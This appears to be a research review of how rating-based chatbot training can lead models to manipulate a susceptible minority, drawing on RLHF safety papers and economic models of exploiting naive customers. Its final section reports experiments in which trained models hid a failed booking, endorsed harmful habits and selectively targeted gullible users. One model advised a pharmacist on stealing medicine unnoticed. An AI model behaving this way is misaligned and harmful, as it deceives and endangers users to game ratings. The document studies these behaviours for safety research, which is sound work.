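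A model that keeps its average harm score within a cap can still be unsafe for many people. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their harm score is negative for safe replies and positive for unsafe ones, so a very safe reply to one prompt can offset an unsafe reply to another. Scores of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a cap of zero even though one reply is unsafe. Similarly, 98 conversations that score −0.1 each can offset two that score 4.9 each.

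Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average score was already below the cap, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the cap made it no safer. Their experiments didn't involve users who differ in susceptibility, but if a model can meet the cap while nearly half of its replies are unsafe, the cap is unlikely to prevent harm to 2% of users.

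### Errors from a population-average model

So far the developer has measured harm correctly for each user. A population-average model of influence instead predicts the same response for everyone. Suppose that a manipulative reply shifts 2% of users by 0.9 and the other 98% by 0.02. The average shift is

$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0376$$

The model predicts a shift of 0.0376 for every user. This is nearly twice the true shift for an ordinary user, but only about 1/24 of the true shift for a susceptible one.

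The model's average prediction is exactly right if the system manipulates everyone, so a developer who checks the model against such a system will find no error. If the system manipulates only the 2%, the model predicts an average shift of 0.00075, but the true average is 0.018. A cap of 0.001 on the average shift would then appear to hold even though the true average was 18 times the cap.

An average penalty based on such a model no longer reduces everyone's harm by the same proportion. In the graded model, the population-average model assigns harm of $0.118a$ to every user, so the best strength becomes $s - 0.118\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty lowers the strength by the same small amount for everyone, but that amount is a large fraction of the strength used on an ordinary user and a very small fraction of the strength used on a susceptible one.

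| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Measure of harm | Harm to each highly susceptible user | Harm to each ordinary user | Share of harm on the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | 1 | 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.5 | Accurate for each user | 0.50 | 0.005 | 67% |
| 0.5 | Population average | 0.94 | 0.004 | 82% |
| 0.85 | Accurate for each user | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 67% |
| 0.85 | Population average | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |

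At a weight of 0.85, the penalty ends all manipulation of ordinary users but lowers the harm to susceptible ones by only a tenth. Average harm falls by 40%, so the developer has some reason to think the penalty works.

### Hidden context in preference learning

A developer can end up with a population-average model without choosing one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when a reward model's training data lacks information that affects people's judgements, which they call *hidden context*. One example is the annotator's identity, because developers usually pool annotators' comparisons anonymously.

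A chatbot that helps students apply to college illustrates the problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model doesn't receive information about income, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

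Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model, trained on enough comparisons of this kind, ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the reply to another one. The count depends on how many people prefer a reply but not on how much it matters to them. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80% of students and gives 20 points to each of the other 20%. Students gain 3.2 points on average, but the reply that mentions the grant still loses the comparison by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

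When a reward model has no information about user type, training it on comparisons between replies protects susceptible users from a chatbot that pursues their approval. If only 2% of users would prefer a manipulative reply to an honest one, the manipulative reply loses 98 to 2, however intensely they like it. With average ratings, a large enough gain from susceptible users could outweigh the others' losses, but in a comparison of two replies, the manipulative one wins only if susceptible users are a majority.

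The same feature makes anonymous comparisons a poor way to measure harm. If a reply helps 98% of people a little and seriously harms the other 2%, most annotators will rank it above a cautious alternative, and a harm model trained on their comparisons will score it as safe. The danger is greatest when a chatbot learns from each user's own ratings and has access to the user's profile, but the harm model that penalizes it has no information about the user. The chatbot can then adapt its behaviour to each person, while the penalty for a given reply is the same whoever receives it.

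### A penalty that uses each person's history

A harm model can avoid this mismatch if it also has information about the individual. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built such a penalty for systems that repeatedly show people a list of items to choose from. They wanted to forecast, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences, and then train it to avoid unwanted changes.

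The researchers represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and the chosen item as a vector $x_t$, so that engagement is the product $u_t^\top x_t$. A neural network takes the lists a user has received and the items he has picked, and outputs a probability distribution over his next preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the network to predict the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they repeatedly feed simulated choices back into the network as if the user had made them.

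They then need to decide which changes are acceptable. Since people's tastes change anyway, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", which are changes that they trust not to be especially problematic. One baseline is that the user keeps his initial preferences. Another is the way his preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance from a safe baseline is

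$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

$D$ measures how much better the chosen items suit the user's current preferences than the preferences he would have had under the baseline. A recommender that changes someone's taste and then caters to the new taste has a large $D$. Penalizing $D$ is equivalent to rewarding the recommender for items that would also have suited the user under the safe baselines. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to engagement under the user's current preferences, his initial preferences, and those he would have had under a random recommender.

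The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 270° than near 80°, so a recommender could earn more engagement near 270°. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted away from this high-engagement region. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove preferences into the region.

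| Total engagement over a trajectory, judged by | No penalty, trained on the true simulated users | Penalty, trained on the true simulated users | No penalty, trained on the learned model | Penalty, trained on the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

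Without the penalty, the recommender served items that users would not have wanted under their original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced current engagement by 30% when the recommender trained on the true simulated users and by 14% when it trained on the learned model. A company that earns money from engagement would notice either loss.

The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the scores of the harmful ones. It estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalized recommender trained on it, while the three scores in the table add up to about 3.3. For the penalized counterpart, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52.

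The network conditions on each user's history, so it can in principle learn that some people's preferences change more readily than others'. A new user has no history, so the network's first forecasts for them are close to a population average. The penalty is also an average over users, and $D$ can be negative for some of them, which allows the kind of compensation that Peng and colleagues describe.

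The experiment doesn't test whether the penalty would protect a susceptible minority. All simulated users had the same "mindset flexibility" (0.9) and differed only in starting preferences and chance events. The scores are means over 1,000 simulated trajectories. The paper's graphs show how preferences spread across the group, but neither they nor the tables show how much the worst-affected users lost.

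The penalty also covers only the harm of changing a user's preferences. A chatbot can exploit the trusting Mateo without changing what he wants, and $D$ is then zero because his preferences match the safe baseline.

### Limits for each user and extra weight on the worst affected

A developer could instead limit the harm to each user separately. In the graded model, a limit of 0.05 per user cuts the harm to a highly susceptible user from 1 to 0.05 and leaves ordinary users at 0.01. The highly susceptible 2% of users then bear 9% of the total harm, down from 67%. The limit works only if harm is measured accurately for each person. The population-average model records a harm of 0.05 at a strength of 0.42, so a highly susceptible user suffers more than eight times the intended limit.

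Peng and colleagues' method comes close to such a limit, although it applies to each prompt and reply instead of each person. They replace every negative harm score with zero before averaging, so safe replies no longer offset unsafe ones. For the scores of −10 and 5, the penalty is then based on an average of 2.5 instead of −2.5. In their experiments with two small language models, this reduced the number of unsafe replies in cases where the average cap had brought no improvement. They concede that finding a model that gives no unsafe replies is extremely hard and may be impossible.

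*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging, so scores of −10 and 5 average to a negative number and incur no penalty. The paper rejects limits on individual replies because they would make training brittle by tying it to the single worst violation. This is a serious objection when harm scores are noisy, since one mistaken score could dominate training. A limit on each user's total over many conversations would be less sensitive to single errors, and would also catch harm that builds up through replies that each look acceptable.

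Another option is to penalize the average harm among the worst-affected users, a measure known as *conditional value at risk*. In the graded model with fitted strength, average harm is 0.03 for all users, 0.21 for the worst-affected 10%, and 1 for the worst-affected 2%. A penalty weight of 0.02 on average harm across all users reduces a highly susceptible user's harm only from 1 to 0.98. The same weight on average harm among the worst-affected 2% reduces that user's harm to about 0.01, the same level as everyone else's, because each user in that group counts 50 times as much in the average.

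Measuring the tail is difficult because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without the chatbot. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, shows how much this matters with an example in which an experiment finds no difference between two groups. Suppose that wellbeing has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 whether or not people use a product. The experiment would produce the same data in two cases. If each person fares the same either way, the product harms nobody. If each person's wellbeing with the product is unrelated to their wellbeing without it, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 points on average.

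Averages within groups can hide harm too. Suppose that 50% of lonely users do well without a chatbot and 60% do well with it. These figures would hold if the chatbot helped 10% and harmed no one, but also if it helped 50% and harmed 40%. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that mild assumptions about how people's outcomes with and without a treatment are related can narrow this range. In some cases, even the lowest estimate is that the treatment harms many people in a group that benefits on average.

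Kallus's partial solution is to sort people by the average effect predicted from their observed characteristics. The harm to the true worst-affected tenth is at least as large as the harm to the worst-affected tenth in that ranking. When he applied this to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling, he found a small average benefit but a loss for a substantial part of the population.

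His method suits targeted manipulation better than many other kinds of harm. A system that targets people has to pick them by cues, so an analyst with the same cues can group users the same way and compare outcomes. The analyst still has to measure an outcome other than ratings, since manipulation raises the ratings given by the people it harms.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on reward models. Their version predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and rates the reply by a value near the bottom of the range. They tested it on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of their model did so for 13%, and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness.

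Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range of predicted scores would help against manipulation if the range reflects the views of many people. A reply that 2% of people love and 98% dislike would get a low score, so training would avoid it even with a user who would have loved it. If the reward model instead predicts only the reaction of the user in the conversation, the whole range is high for a susceptible user, and using the bottom of it makes no difference.

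### Why worst-group methods can overlook manipulated users

Several methods for training language models protect minorities by giving priority to the least satisfied group. In Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the policy maximizes the reward of whichever group has the lowest:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_u\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r_u$ is a reward model for group $u$. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, because the method finds them. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that annotator's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Training then updates the policy to increase the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

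MaxMin training addresses the tendency of a single reward model to predict a minority's preferences poorly. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups of equal size, it predicted one group's preferences with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority. Judged by the minority's preferences, a chatbot trained on the unequal data beat the starting model in 45% of comparisons, while the MaxMin version did so in 60%. However, their method for finding groups started from two groups of equal size, so the results don't show that it would find a group of 2%.

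The larger problem is that the method defines the worst-off group by its ratings. Suppose ordinary and susceptible users both rate honest replies at 7, and manipulation raises the susceptible users' rating to 10. The lowest group rating is 7 with or without the manipulation, so the objective does not discourage it.

A worst-group objective can also encourage manipulation. If susceptible users wanted reassurance and rate honest replies at only 5, they are the group with the lowest ratings, so training concentrates on raising them. Manipulating these users lifts the lowest rating from 5 to 7, which counts as a large improvement. The objective would protect them if it compared groups by harm instead of by ratings, but that would require the same accurate measurements as the other remedies.

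One possible solution is to use the ratings people would have given before the system influenced them. This works for Bob, who would count as badly off no matter how much he came to enjoy conspiracy content. But Carroll and colleagues, who devised that example, warn that relying on initial preferences can lock in bad ones. They describe a therapy chatbot user, Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

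## Economic and security models of exploiting naive people

Long before companies trained chatbots on ratings, economists and security researchers modelled how to profit from a mix of naive people, who fall for a trick, and wary people, who don't. The exploiters in these models are scammers, hotels, banks and online shops, which maximize money instead of ratings. Naive people are often safer when they are rare, but much of that safety disappears once the exploiter can recognize them.

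### Scammers who let the gullible select themselves

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, models a single attacker who has to decide whom to target. A share $d$ of people are "viable", meaning that an attack on them always brings a net profit of $G$. An attack on anyone else wastes effort worth $C$. The attacker can't observe who is viable but can give each person a score, which tends to be higher for viable people. If he attacks a share $h$ of viable people and a share $f$ of the others, his expected profit per person in the population is

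$$d\,h\,G - (1-d)\,f\,C$$

If a fraction $d$ of people are viable targets, each success gains $G$, and each failure costs $C$, attacking everyone is profitable only if $d > C/(G+C)$. The same threshold applies to a chatbot that has no cues about which users are susceptible. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. An attacker who can score people by how likely they are to be viable should start with the highest scores and stop when the likelihood ratio falls to $\frac{1-d}{d} \times \frac{C}{G}$. This is also the chatbot's cut-off for acting on a cue.

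In Herley's worked example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and a random viable person scores higher than a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The formula above gives the profits in the last row.

| | 10% of people viable | 1% of people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people attacked | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Other people attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims per 10,000 people | 818 | 34 |
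| Profit per 10,000 people, in units of $C$ | About 5,700 | About 180 |

When viable targets become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24 and profit by a factor of about 32. Two-thirds of the remaining viable targets escape because the attacker can't reach them without wasting too much effort on other people.

People are also safer when their vulnerabilities differ. If the 1% consists of 20 equally large groups, each vulnerable to a different trick, the best strategy reaches only about 2% of viable people instead of 34%. A chatbot would face the same difficulty if some users responded to flattery, others to fear and others to conspiracy theories, and it had to learn to recognize each weakness separately.

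The scam Herley studies promises a share of a hidden fortune. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although many people associate Nigeria with this fraud. Herley argues that an absurd story puts off wary people before the scammer spends time on them. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person backs out before paying.

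Suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay. Each payer brings him a net $2,000, and each failed correspondence costs him $20 worth of time. A plausible email draws replies from 80 payers and 10,000 others, so he loses $40,000. An absurd email draws replies from 50 payers and 500 others, so he makes $90,000. These figures are invented. Herley supports his explanation with the model and the catalogue, without data on what scammers earn.

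A chatbot can benefit from similar self-selection without choosing its users. If wary people dislike its flattery and leave, a larger share of the ratings comes from susceptible users. For example, if 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible and 90% of the resistant users leave, susceptible users make up 17% of the remaining 1,180. If manipulating a susceptible user gains as much reward as manipulating a resistant user loses, the likelihood ratio needed for manipulation to raise expected reward falls from 49 to 4.9. The company loses customers, but a training objective that averages over the remaining conversations doesn't include that loss.

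Herley adds that an attacker with rare victims faces a "Catch-22". The attacker needs an accurate score to make a profit, but building one might take hundreds of examples of victims, which he can't find profitably without the score. He also has only his own results to learn from, because rival criminals have no reason to share theirs. A chatbot company is in a better position because it collects ratings from all its users in the course of normal business. If one user in 10,000 is susceptible, a service with ten million users has 1,000 of them.

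He proposes adding decoys as a defence: people who look like promising victims but never pay. In one of his examples, adding enough decoys to make viable targets ten times rarer cuts the number of victims by a factor of 45. A developer could try something similar by training on simulated users who show signs of susceptibility but give manipulation low ratings. In the earlier example, where a cue picked out 180 susceptible and 98 resistant users, adding 83 decoys with the same cue would make manipulation unprofitable if each success gained as much reward as each failure lost. The developer would have to know which cue to copy.

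### Hotels that charge everyone the same hidden price

A scammer pursues only some people, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows how naive people can lose money even when a firm makes everyone the same offer. In the model, firms sell a basic product and an optional extra, and can hide the price of the extra at no cost. Naive customers choose a firm by the basic price alone. Wary customers expect the hidden price to be high and can avoid the extra by making some effort in advance.

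Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. The hotel can charge up to $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing. A wary guest can avoid these charges with $10 worth of effort, for instance by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. In a fully competitive market, hotels make no profit overall, so they use whatever they earn on extras to lower room prices.

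If a hotel raises the price of extras from $10 to $20, it earns $10 more from each naive guest but loses $10 from each wary guest, who now avoids them. The higher price raises profit only if more than half of guests are naive. In general, Gabaix and Laibson find that firms hide a high price when the naive share exceeds the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its maximum price. This is again $c/(g+c)$, where $g$ is the extra income from a naive guest and $c$ is the lost income from a wary one.

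| Share of guests who are naive | Room price | Price of extras | Total cost to a naive guest | Total cost to a wary guest, including effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| 60% | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 |
| 90% | $82 | $20 | $102 | $92 |
| 100% | $80 | $20 | $100 | No wary guests |

When 60% of guests are naive, each naive guest pays $8 more than the stay costs the hotel, and part of that money subsidizes cheap rooms for wary guests. The harm falls on naive guests even though the hotel treats all guests the same way, as the shopping chatbot does when it makes its pitch to everyone. Each naive guest loses less as naive guests become more common, because there are fewer wary guests to subsidize. If all guests are naive, nobody loses anything, since the cheap room exactly offsets the expensive extras.

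An honest competitor may have no incentive to expose the practice. Suppose that all guests are naive and a hotel called Transparent advertises a $100 room with free extras, while warning people about the charges elsewhere. A guest who believes the warning can now book the rival's $80 room and avoid the extras with $10 worth of effort, for a total of $90. Transparent has taught people to exploit its rival and gained no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

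Some customers do learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that people pay fewer extra bank fees the longer they have been with a bank. This learning depends on people eventually seeing the charge. Someone whose chatbot has praised a bad decision sees no such charge, and may never connect the consequences with the praise.

### Banks that recognize naive customers

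The hotel in this example can't tell its guests apart, so when few of them are naive, the wary majority keeps the price of extras down. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, ask what happens when a firm has information about who is naive. In their introductory example, a monopoly bank charges a fixed fee for an account and a fee of $a$ for each dollar of overdraft. All customers expect to overdraw $2-a$ dollars, and wary customers do. Naive customers overdraw another $2 by mistake, perhaps by mistiming a bill, and get no benefit from the extra borrowing.

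Since everyone expects the same costs, naive customers won't pay a higher fixed fee than wary ones. The bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee. A higher overdraft fee also discourages useful overdrafts, so the bank must reduce the fixed fee to keep its customers. If a share $\alpha$ of customers is naive, profit per customer is

$$5 + 2\alpha a - \frac{a^2}{2}$$

and the best overdraft fee is $2\alpha$. This has the same form as the graded model of manipulation, with a susceptibility of 2 for naive customers and 0 for wary ones. If 2% of customers are naive, the formulas give the following results.

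| | Same fees for everyone | Fees fitted to each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee for naive customers, per dollar | $0.04 | $2 |
| Overdraft fee for wary customers, per dollar | $0.04 | $0 |
| Loss to each naive customer | $0.08 | $4 |
| Bank's average profit per customer | $5.0008 | $5.04 |

Naive customers bear all of the loss in both columns, but the loss is 50 times as large when the bank can recognize them. The fee for recognized naive customers is $2 no matter how rare they are, just as the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't depend on how many users are susceptible. Recognizing them raises the bank's average profit by less than 1%. Naive customers lose two dollars for every dollar the bank gains, because the higher fee also deters them from overdrafts that would have been useful.

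The effect on total welfare, the combined gains and losses of customers and firms, depends on the market. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that welfare falls in the bank example. It can rise when wary people go to trouble to avoid a charge. For example, a mobile phone customer may skip useful calls for fear of going over a monthly limit. A provider that recognizes her as wary has no reason to charge her for extra minutes, so she makes the calls. A monopoly provider charges naive customers more, but this moves money from them to the company without reducing the total. Like an average penalty, total welfare can therefore look better while naive people lose more.

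In a third kind of market, sellers gain nothing from knowing which buyers are naive. A car dealer can offer worthless rust-proofing to every buyer, because he loses nothing when the wary ones decline.

Competition doesn't solve the problem in this model, because customers compare banks by the costs they expect, and they don't expect their own mistakes. Competition lowers the fixed fee but leaves the overdraft fee the same as under monopoly. With 2% naive customers and perfect competition, fitted fees make each naive customer $1.92 worse off and each wary customer slightly worse off, while the banks' profits stay at zero. In Johnen (2015), information about which customers are naive also weakens competition between firms, and disclosing that information to all firms benefits consumers.

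Heidhues and Kőszegi concede that direct evidence of firms targeting naive customers is limited. They cite Ru and Schoar, who found that credit card companies sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates but high late fees and penalty rates. This fits the model, but those borrowers may differ in ways unrelated to naivety. Requiring consent before a firm uses personal data may not protect naive people. In further work, Heidhues and Kőszegi find that they agree too readily because they don't realize the firm will use the information to exploit them.

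### Platforms that know what will look good

More information about a person can also lead to better service. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, study when this information helps users and when it hurts them. In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, each of high or low quality. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning they seem fine at first because nothing reveals their faults. The gloss wears off at a rate $\rho$, after which bad news about the product can reach the user. One example is a mobile game that attracts people with fine graphics and easy early wins, then earns money from in-game purchases.

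Before the platform has much data, it knows no more about the products than the user does. Once it has data on similar people, it can tell which products will be glossy to this user. The user doesn't realize this and draws no conclusions from what the platform offers. A good product is worth $1, and the price at any moment equals the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good.

Suppose that the user gives each of two products a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad products are glossy. If one of the two is glossy and the other isn't, the glossy one is certainly bad. By Bayes' rule, the other has a two-thirds chance of being good:

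$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

| What the platform knows, and how long gloss lasts | What it offers first | Chance that the first product is good |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know which product is glossy | Either product | 1/3 |
| Knows, and gloss fades quickly | The product without gloss | 2/3 |
| Knows, and gloss lasts a long time | The glossy product | 0 |

When gloss fades quickly, bad news would soon end sales of the glossy product, so the platform earns more by steering the user to the better one. When gloss lasts, the user keeps buying. The absence of bad news raises his estimate of the product's quality, so the price of a worthless product climbs from 50 cents towards 67 cents. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that data raise the platform's profit in both cases, but the user's expected welfare rises if gloss fades fast enough and falls if it lasts long enough.

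More choice can make matters worse, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy product. In this example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy rises from 44% with two products to 94% with ten. A chatbot chooses from a practically unlimited number of replies, and some of them will probably appeal to a given user more than they help him.

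Quick discovery protects users in this model because the platform loses later sales. A chatbot that learns from immediate ratings doesn't have that incentive. The booking assistant only had to hide its error until the customer gave it a good rating, which he did before he reached the restaurant. Training on later ratings or on whether people come back would bring the chatbot closer to the platform in the model, although it would also reward manipulation that people never discover.

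Acemoglu and colleagues assume only one kind of user and leave differences in sophistication for future research, so their results don't show that harm falls on a minority. But if some people take much longer than others to see through a given approach, the same reasoning suggests that a platform able to identify these people would manipulate them and help everyone else.

### How far the comparison with a trained chatbot holds

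Like the scammer and the hotel, a chatbot trained on ratings gains more from some people than from others and loses something by choosing the wrong person. The scammer loses time, the hotel loses a sale, and the chatbot gets a bad rating. Herley notes that spammers lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong person, so they have little reason to be selective.

Bad ratings deter manipulation less than it might seem, because most people never rate a reply. Suppose delighted susceptible users rate one manipulative reply in five, annoyed resistant users rate one in twenty, and silence counts as zero. If good and bad ratings are equally strong, the average gain from a susceptible user is four times the average loss from a resistant one. Manipulation therefore raises the chatbot's expected reward whenever the chance that a user is susceptible is above 20%, compared with 50% if everyone left a rating.

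The comparison doesn't hold for prices. Competing hotels pass on what they take from naive guests as cheaper rooms, which helps wary guests and partly compensates naive ones. A chatbot can't pass on a high rating, so the size of the subsidies in these models doesn't show who gains from its manipulation. Prices also measure the firm's gain and the customer's loss in the same units, whereas a two-point rise in a rating can come from harmless flattery or from encouragement to use heroin.

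Competition could discourage chatbot companies from manipulating users, because a user who notices manipulation can switch to another chatbot and companies have reputations to protect. But chatbot users, like bank customers, choose based on what they can notice, and a user who enjoys being manipulated has little reason to leave. To win him over, a rival that warned him about the manipulation would have to offer something he liked better than the flattery.

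The scammer and the bank also act deliberately. They estimate how many people are naive and choose a strategy accordingly, whereas a chatbot's training only reinforces replies that received good ratings. Nobody at the company needs to want the manipulation or know about it. Training also doesn't depend on estimates, which can be badly wrong. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker who overestimates the number of victims, the profit from each and the accuracy of his score earns nearly 7,000 times less than he expected. A chatbot in training also can't go bankrupt, whereas a scammer who starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. However, the scammers and firms in these models start out knowing the most profitable strategy, while training has to find it.

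## Training experiments in which few users could be manipulated

A chatbot trained on ratings might never learn to manipulate a few people and treat everyone else well, even when that strategy earns the most reward. Williams and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question, the one that produced the replies to the two Mateos. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, first in populations where everyone was susceptible and then in populations where few were.

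### How the training worked

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from each user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and used the updated version in the next round. They continued until ratings stopped rising and examined the version with the highest average rating, which a company would probably release.

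The rating model was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, told to judge the reply as the user would and score it from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up, and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down. The other seven-eighths were not used in training, much as most real users never click either button. The researchers used this method because language models asked to click thumbs themselves were very bad at leaving most replies unrated.

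Standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which thumbs don't provide. KTO, a method by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only single replies labelled good or bad. It measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to give reply $y$ in conversation $x$ than a reference version of the model:

$$\rho = \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Apart from weights that balance the two kinds of example, training then maximizes the average of

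$$\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big) & \text{for a good reply}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho)\big) & \text{for a bad reply}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $z$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. The objective rises when good replies become more likely and bad ones less likely, with diminishing returns as the change grows. The formula does not depend on why a user liked a reply.

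Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for the conversations. No opening appeared twice in a run, so the chatbot couldn't succeed by memorizing which reply had pleased which user.

### When every user is susceptible

In the first experiments, all the simulated users would reward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained a separate model in each of four settings.

| Setting | What users want | What the model learned to do | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
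|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Approval for a harmful habit or plan | Encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | A reservation, although the booking tool always fails | Hide the failure | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Personal advice | Guidance on a risky step they are unsure about | Play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agreement with their ideology | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

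The starting model almost always behaved properly, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. This surprised Williams and colleagues, who suggest that KTO may be good at picking up small changes in harmless replies that raise ratings.

One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medicine from work to sell would be like a temporary loan, and advised her on how to do it unnoticed. Another encouraged an organ transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication.

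The advice setting favoured this outcome, because simulated users who took the risky step consistently enjoyed it and could then give later replies higher ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that both this and a booking tool that always fails are unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, and they say that only experiments in real use could establish how often it does.

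### When few users are susceptible

The researchers mixed susceptible and resistant users only in the therapy setting, where they thought it least realistic that everyone would reward harmful advice. Each user had a stored profile. The researchers asked Claude to include a trait in susceptible users' profiles implying that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easily convinced by it. They asked for traits implying independence in resistant users' profiles.

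The two groups also had different rating instructions. In conversations about overspending, for example, the instructions described a susceptible user as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and a resistant user as wanting it to advise against it. Both groups disliked refusals to engage and replies that were repetitive or sounded scripted.

Under these instructions, susceptible users are less gullible than their profiles suggest. Williams and colleagues point out that these users consistently reward validation of the harmful action they already lean towards, and nothing else. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot can learn through training to identify people who reward harmful validation, not people it could talk into something they didn't want.

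When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to behave harmfully towards them and properly towards everyone else. The table compares each group's ratings of this model with its ratings of a model trained only on susceptible users. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from resistant users | Average if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
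| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |
| Trained with 100% susceptible | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

The model trained only on susceptible users also gave harmful encouragement to resistant users, who rated it very badly. Nothing in its training had penalized such encouragement. When 98% of users in training were resistant, their ratings kept the model from treating them this way, and they were slightly more satisfied than before.

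In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues report almost no difference in harmful behaviour towards susceptible users, whatever those users' share of the population. They also wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares. But exploitation seems to have been less complete when susceptible users were rare, since their ratings rose only about half as much when they made up 2% of the training population as when they made up 100%.

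Both findings can be true because of how the researchers measured harm. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each conversation, then counted the share that scored above the midpoint. A half-hearted endorsement of a bad plan can therefore count the same as an enthusiastic one.

The choice of which version to examine may also have contributed. With 2% of users susceptible, the average rating rose by 0.39 points, and about nine-tenths of that came from resistant users. Raising susceptible users' ratings from 6.50 to 8.61 would have added only another 0.04. A researcher who picks the version with the highest average is therefore selecting mostly for how well it serves resistant users, and could easily pass over one that exploits susceptible users more fully.

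According to the forum post, the absolute number of susceptible users in the training data matters more than their share. A language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris, and it can likewise learn about a small group of users from enough examples. This fits the earlier result that the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't depend on how common recognizable users are. If so, a short run with few susceptible users might end before the model has fully learned the behavior, which could also explain the lower rating of 6.50.

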